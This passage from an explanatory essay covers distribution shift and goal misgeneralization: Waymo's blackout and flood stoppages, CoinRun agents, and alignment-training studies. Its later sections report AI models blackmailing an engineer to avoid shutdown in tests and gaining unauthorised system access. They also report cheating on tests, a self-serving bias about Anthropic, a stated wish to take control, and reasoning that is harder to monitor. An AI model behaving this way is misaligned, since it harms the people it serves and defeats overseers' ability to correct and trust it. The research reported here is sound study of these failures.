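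This is strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat patterns from their training. It also weakens the assumption, in the argument from 2020, that a system will be helpless beyond its record. But it does not settle how a model will behave when familiar rules change. A player who starts an ARC game without instructions has every reason to explore, while someone who has done a job for years has much less reason to if the job looks the same as it did yesterday. The games also show the result of each action immediately, whereas a bad loan may take two years to fail. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

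A closer test would let a model master a game and then change one rule without notice. Researchers would measure how many moves the model makes before it flags a possible change, and whether it then rechecks only the rule that failed or everything it had learned. They could also vary how long the model plays under the old rule, since long success might make it slower to flag a change.

### The San Francisco blackout

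Driverless cars meet unusual conditions on public streets, where a mistake can hurt someone and there may be little time to search for information. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the largest fleet of driverless taxis in the United States. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these confirmations early on, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed.

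Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's utilities regulator that it had detected dark traffic signals as early as noon, and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose well above normal. Employees took longer to answer, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and were of a kind the regulator counts as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its account of a later city hearing, but that is roughly the number of stops,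 and some cars stopped more than once.

The same account shows that a stationary car can be a serious problem. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

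In the terms used for the models of 2020, much of this was a covariate shift. A dark signal still meant a four-way stop, but dark signals had become far more common. The cars may still have judged each intersection well, but the help they shared failed. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, gave Fortune (2025) much the same diagnosis, calling the problem an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

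### Why help for one car can fail for a fleet

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance employees on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). How often cars request help is not public. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a senator's questions disclosed this figure, so the following calculation uses invented rates.

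If each car in a fleet of 3,000 needs help once every two hours, and an employee takes one minute to answer each request, the fleet produces 25 requests a minute and keeps 25 employees busy on average. If the requests are independent, the number of busy employees will usually stay between about 15 and 35. With 70 people on duty, the company would almost never run short, and years of smooth operation would suggest that it had more staff than it needed.

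Now suppose a blackout affects some of the cars, and each of them asks for help after every ten minutes of driving. The cars elsewhere keep about 20 employees busy, which leaves 50. A car in the blackout spends 10 minutes driving, some time waiting and 1 minute getting an answer. The 50 employees can answer 50 requests a minute, so when they are all busy,

number of cars = 50 × (10 + wait + 1)

which gives

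wait = (number of cars)/50 − 11 minutes

| Cars in the blackout | Average wait | Cars driving | Cars getting an answer | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | about 1 | about 0 | 0 |
| 300 | none | 273 | 27 | 0 |
| 550 | none | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| 600 | 1 minute | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| 800 | 5 minutes | 500 | 50 | 250 |
| 1,600 | 21 minutes | 500 | 50 | 1,050 |

With up to 550 cars in the blackout, no car waits, apart from brief delays when requests happen to bunch together. Above that number, each extra car adds one more to those standing still. A trial with 300 cars would not reveal this. The early hours of the real blackout, when the cars had no notable problems, were similarly reassuring.

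Small changes in the work can make the shortage much worse. If intersections become harder to judge and each answer takes two minutes instead of one, the wait for 800 cars rises from 5 minutes to 20, and 500 of them are waiting at any moment. Stationary cars can also block each other, which produces more requests. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so employees might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car's request separately.

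More staff would raise the threshold, but reducing the number of requests is probably cheaper. Waymo told the regulator that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and that the company can mark a region as having a blackout. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, said at the hearing that cars in such a region need not contact an employee about dark signals. In the example, if marking the region cut requests to one for every 40 minutes of driving, the same 50 employees could serve 2,050 cars without a wait.

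Here, as when the French engineers used the lockdown date, people supply a fact that the system could not safely infer from its own inputs. But if a mark that covers a whole region is wrong, or if police are directing traffic at some of the intersections, many cars may make the same mistake at once.

An operator can know about a change without knowing how long it will last. Waymo knew of the outage all afternoon. It delayed suspending the service partly because it normally let riders finish their trips. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the utility's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. An AI system that read those estimates would have had the same problem.

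### Floods, dead batteries and closed freeways

The repairs for dark signals could not help much with flooding. On the morning of 18 November 2026, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger reported spending an hour and a half in a car that had pulled over more than ten times. The passenger could no longer reach customer support. Waymo stopped its service around 11 am. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* reports that Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and had already reduced its fleet.

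Stopping at floodwater is reasonable, since a driver who cannot tell how deep the water is should probably not go in. At about the same time, firefighters had to rescue two people stuck in their cars on another flooded road. But the Waymo car held up everyone behind it, while a human driver might have backed up or moved to the side.

A driverless car that stops to wait can also become stranded. In heavy traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, some Waymo cars apparently ran out of battery and blocked the street. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that employees and the fire department needed several hours to clear them.

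In other cases the cars did not stop when they should have. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after three cars entered an active construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles forming a blockade, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. A fallback that activates only when the car's software detects uncertainty does not help if the software detects none, and a larger remote staff would not have helped unless something had prompted a request for assistance.

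### What the average safety record can hide

These failures come from cars with a very good safety record. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles over the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over that distance. An independent study by the IIHS, an American insurers' research institute, found 81% fewer injury crashes in four cities, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

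The record covers crashes but not delays, so it leaves out most of what went wrong in the blackout. For example, it would not include an ambulance's 40-minute wait behind a stationary car. The comparison also excludes freeways. The advantage ranges from 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco, the city with the best-known stoppages.

Even if an unusual day caused crashes, the average would hardly change. Suppose each of the 829 cars in the blackout had driven 100 miles there and crashed ten times as often as human drivers normally do, though nothing suggests that they did. They would have added about three injury crashes to a total of roughly 183, and the published reduction would have fallen from 82.1% to 81.8%.

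The average risk per mile is still the right measure for many decisions. A city that banned the cars because of the blackout might give up a large reduction in injuries to avoid a few bad evenings. But a fire department needs to know what happens when hundreds of cars stop at once, which may be on the day it gets the most calls. Waymo would have to publish how long its cars block traffic under different conditions. At the hearing, its representatives declined to disclose how long disabled vehicles had obstructed the streets.

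### When stopping is a safe response

Stopping at least keeps a driverless car from running anyone over, but the effects of stopping vary a good deal among AI systems. When a chatbot declines to answer a question about recent news, the user usually loses a few minutes. The Michigan hospital could switch off its sepsis alarm because doctors and nurses went on looking for sepsis. Grid operators needed a demand forecast, but they could have fallen back on the previous day's figures.

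Stopping is more dangerous when events continue without the system. A trading program that halts in a crash still holds its investments while prices fall. Software that monitors a network for intruders leaves it unwatched if it shuts down because the traffic looks strange, when an attack may be under way. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database may leave some records in both databases and others in neither. These systems need a safer fallback than stopping, such as reducing investments by a fixed rule, keeping a simpler monitor running, or undoing the unfinished step.

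The queue can form in an office as well as on a street. Suppose a company has 200 AI purchasing agents, and each needs a ten-minute approval from a person once a week. One employee can handle this in about 33 hours a week. If a new customs rule makes all 200 agents stop on the same morning, the last will wait more than four working days. Agents that run on the same model, or that read one another's work, are especially likely to stop together. A second AI system could clear the queue faster, but only if it knew the new rule, which it might not if it had learned from the same records as the agents.

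An operator can avoid some of these problems by pausing service in advance. Five days after the November floods, with more storms and unusually high tides forecast, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before conditions could strand its cars. It could not have taken the same precaution before the substation fire, which nobody had forecast.

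## When skills carry over to new conditions and aims do not

The models that failed in 2020 gave people wrong numbers. A system that takes actions can also fail in new conditions by pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, while still driving, buying or programming as skilfully as before. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents, which are programs that choose actions, by *reinforcement learning*. In this method, developers specify a reward for certain outcomes, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it acts capably in new conditions but earns little of the intended reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different one. An agent that merely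 gets stuck has lost its skill, which is a *capability failure*.

This definition concerns behaviour, so it does not require that the agent wants anything. To make it exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's moves. According to one, the agent is heading for some goal:

p(moves | goal-directed) = sum over all possible goals of p(moves | goal) × p(goal)

The other explanation uses a similar sum over simple rules that respond only to what is in front of the agent. If the reward is low but the goal-directed explanation fits better on average, the agent has misgeneralized. The researchers tried this on artificial paths through a small grid. The probability of the goal-directed explanation was above 99.9% for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and about 7% for one that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex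 settings, where researchers have to infer the aim from what the agent does.

Misgeneralization is a different problem from a badly chosen reward. A system that exploits a badly chosen reward scores well on it, like the AI agents that cheated to pass a faulty test. An agent that misgeneralizes scores poorly, even though its reward may have been right.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. They trained it on 100,000 computer-generated levels, too varied for it to succeed by memorising moves. The coin was at the far right of every training level, next to a wall.

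For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still navigated the level competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Training did not favor "get the coin" over "go right", because an agent with either aim would score the same on every training level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both agents succeed on 90% of the original levels. If the coin is moved, the agent that seeks it still succeeds 90% of the time, while the one that goes right reaches it by accident 30% of the time.

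| Position of the coin | Agent that seeks the coin | Agent that goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the end | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Random in 2% of levels | 9.00 | 8.88 |
| Random in every level | 9.00 | 3.00 |

While the coin is always at the end, more training gives the agent no reason to prefer the coin to going right. The agent learned to go right, probably because that is easier. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. A developer could easily overlook a gap of 0.12 points in an average score, but training keeps adjusting the agent toward the higher reward.

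A good average reward in training, like a grocery model's good test score, does not guarantee good performance in other conditions. The failures of 2020 illustrate this, but Instacart's model had no aim that could go wrong while its skill remained intact. The failures therefore provide no evidence about how often a system that acts will stay skilful and pursue the wrong thing.

### Which aim an agent learns

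More varied training helps, but it is hard to know how much variety is enough. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). When they spread the coin over the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. Variety helped less in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in or near the top right corner. Those agents kept using the location as a guide until the area in which the cheese could appear was quite large.

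*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to seek the coin without receiving any reward information in the test levels, but it did continue learning in those levels. A developer who cannot foresee the new conditions has no equivalent levels in which to train an agent.

The aim an agent learns can also be hard to guess. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape generally mattered more than colour.

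Brown and Young tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. They gave every object a score based on some of an agent's choices, and in 90% of the remaining pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents were therefore fairly consistent in conditions they had not been trained for. Those trained on one object and then another kept some preference for features of the first, even if the second stage of training did not reward those features. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the order of training. These agents were very simple, but the result suggests that developers might one day foresee the aims of larger systems.

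Consistent choices do not always come from one mistaken aim. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose moves and another that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place where its estimate was highest.

### Language models in unfamiliar roles

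Developers also train language models on a selection of tasks and then release them into a much wider range of uses. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small model to show what can go wrong. They took multiple-choice questions and labelled each one A or B. From examples, the model learned to answer as one of two characters with about equal probability. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and declined those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. In effect,

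model's behaviour = w × Alice's behaviour + (1 − w) × Bob's behaviour

with w at about one half. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning using only questions labelled A, with a reward for correct answers.

| Label | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 63% |
| B | 40% | 0% |

Alice earned more reward, so w rose almost to 1, and the model declined every question labelled B. It was still able to answer them, because the questions under the two labels were identical.

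In another experiment, the labels were years. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model's performance on them but left it underperforming on 2026 and 2027 tasks. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. Regular retraining, which helped many forecasters after 2020, would have left this model underperforming on the next year's tasks each time. Barzdukas and colleagues built these failures into their models on purpose, so the results show that such failures are possible but not how often they happen.

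Anthropic's Claude 4 models provide a less artificial case. In fictional tests, they and other companies' models sometimes pursued a goal through severely harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's behaviour largely to a gap in its safety training. The vast majority of that training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model did not act on its own with software tools. Claude could use the tools in the tests well enough, but the restraint it showed in conversation did not fully carry over.

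Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, including their "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Breaking into a system takes skill, so these were not simply capability failures. They are not clear cases of goal misgeneralization either, because people had set the task and it is uncertain what training had taught the models about the task's limits.

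A badly behaved model may not have a stable hidden aim. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on narrow data contradicted themselves when researchers sampled several answers to the same question. One model's answers included both a stated wish to take control of any system it was part of and a denial that it had hidden goals.

### Whether alignment training carries over

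Developers use *alignment training* to give a model the aims and restraints they intend. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of this training on Claude Sonnet 4, using three fictional situations in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Without extra training, the model did so 22% of the time on average.

The most direct remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas. The researchers generated about 10,000 examples, some 30 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words), in which an AI passed up the harmful option. Training on these had surprisingly little effect. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning worked much better. So did a quite different set of conversations, in which the AI had no tools and no dilemma of its own but advised a user who faced one.

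| Extra training | Tokens | Harmful behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, harmful option refused | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, refused with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas of that kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data achieved the same result as training on the larger set of test-like dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also did better on a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour, while training on test-like dilemmas did not improve results on audits of this kind. Such training can be worse than useless for safety, because it improves the test result without making the model much better elsewhere, and the developer loses a way of detecting the problem.

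Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The stories were not about blackmail, but training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Work by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) suggests why explanations might help. The researchers first trained models on documents about a *model spec*, a developer's description of intended behaviour, and then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. The examples were compatible with more than one set of values, just as the CoinRun levels were compatible with more than one aim, and the documents influenced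 which values the model learned.

OpenAI researchers found wide effects with a different method. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The model scored higher on 44 of 53 other tests than one trained with the same amount of computing, and significantly lower on three. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. When the conversations concerned only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health.

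The gains depended on the reward. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the tests they checked. Even the successful training left much room for improvement. On a test that tempts models to cheat at impossible programming tasks, health-only training raised the score from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher is better.

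Narrow training can also lead to broader bad behaviour. For example, models trained to write insecure code may start to deceive people and give harmful advice, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. OpenAI linked this effect to patterns of internal activity that resemble a misaligned character, and found that a little further training, even on unrelated data, could reverse it.

These results are encouraging, but Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

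Lindsey's judgement can be reconciled with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, because some alignment training can carry over a long way even if most attempts do not. The researchers' first attempt generalized poorly, and they arrived at the advice data after trying many variants. Success also depended on details, such as the last step in preparing that data, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19% instead of 1%.

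Researchers may also form different impressions of the same model depending on which situations they study. Suppose a model faces ten equally common kinds of situation and misbehaves 20% of the time in each. Training reduces the rate to 1% in eight of them and doesn't change it in the other two. The average falls from 20% to 4.8%, and a test based on any of the eight would suggest that the problem had almost gone. But five sixths of the remaining misbehaviour would come from the other two. Lindsey's team investigates cases in which models have misbehaved, so it would mainly see those two kinds of situation.

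The results might also depend on the model. Kutasov and colleagues mainly used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are well behind Anthropic's current models, and they say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale.

### How competence can hide the failure

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a loss of skill. An incapable agent can cause accidents, but a capable one can use its abilities to cause outcomes its developers would consider arbitrarily bad. People can also take longer to notice that an agent has the wrong goal when it acts skillfully.

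Suppose a company trains an AI agent to buy parts, and that in training the cheapest parts always lasted as long as the others. The agent could learn to look for the lowest price instead of the best value. Then one supplier quietly lowers its standards. A clumsy agent might place the same order twice, and a puzzled employee would look into it. A skilled agent negotiates a discount, gets the parts delivered on time and writes a clear report, so nothing seems wrong until machines start to break down. As a rough approximation,

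total harm = harm per day × days until someone notices

Suppose the clumsy agent costs the company $1,000 a day and someone stops it after two days, for a total of $2,000. The skilled agent has earned enough trust through its skill to buy parts for five factories, so it costs $5,000 a day, and its skill also delays anyone noticing the problem for 100 days. The total is $500,000, or 250 times as much.

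A small bias can similarly go unnoticed in a competent answer. Qureshi describes research by Owain Evans in which users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, its developer, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI, a bias that a user could not have detected by asking only once.

More capable models may also be harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other software can check this reasoning for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

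Broad training may even make failures more likely to take the form of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues regard varied training as a precondition for it, since an agent with narrow training tends to break down in new conditions before it can pursue any aim. Varied training can improve an agent's skills without distinguishing the intended aim from others. The CoinRun levels, for example, varied in almost everything except the position of the coin.

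### Understanding what people want

A modern language model has a large advantage over the CoinRun agent because it was trained on a great deal of text about what people want. It would probably infer that a coin in a game is there to be collected, and it could request clarification if the goal was unclear. A purchasing agent with similar training might infer that a company asking for cheap parts also wants them to last. More capable models should be better at such inferences, which is a good reason to doubt that they will repeat the CoinRun agent's mistake in its simple form.

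But a model can understand an intention without acting on it. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) describes tests in which researchers gave models a goal, such as keeping as many gold rings as possible. A user then made an ambiguous request whose obvious meaning conflicted with that goal. Some models recognised the ambiguity and chose the less likely meaning because it suited the goal. The tests show that a better grasp of language can also serve an aim that conflicts with the user's, though they do not show that models develop such aims in training, because the researchers supplied the goal.

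Training therefore has to get a model to act on its knowledge of what people want. The advice data and the constitution documents are the best evidence that explanations can help, because they changed how models acted in situations very different from those in the training text. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes going further by training models on decisions such as whether to evade human control. It also warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system, which might discover the lie.

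Researchers disagree about how long a trained character will last. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers behind *Teaching Claude Why*, wrote in the LessWrong post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Another LessWrong post, *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, argues that models trained to reason no longer simply imitate a character, so there is less reason to expect Claude's character to persist in much more capable systems.

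The finding that alignment gains lasted through reinforcement learning is some evidence against this. But Kutasov and colleagues tested it on a small model, in training environments designed to make the model less harmful. They do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Developers now apply far more reinforcement learning to skills such as programming, where a model can sometimes earn a reward without doing what anyone wanted. A trained character is most likely to be lost under this kind of training.
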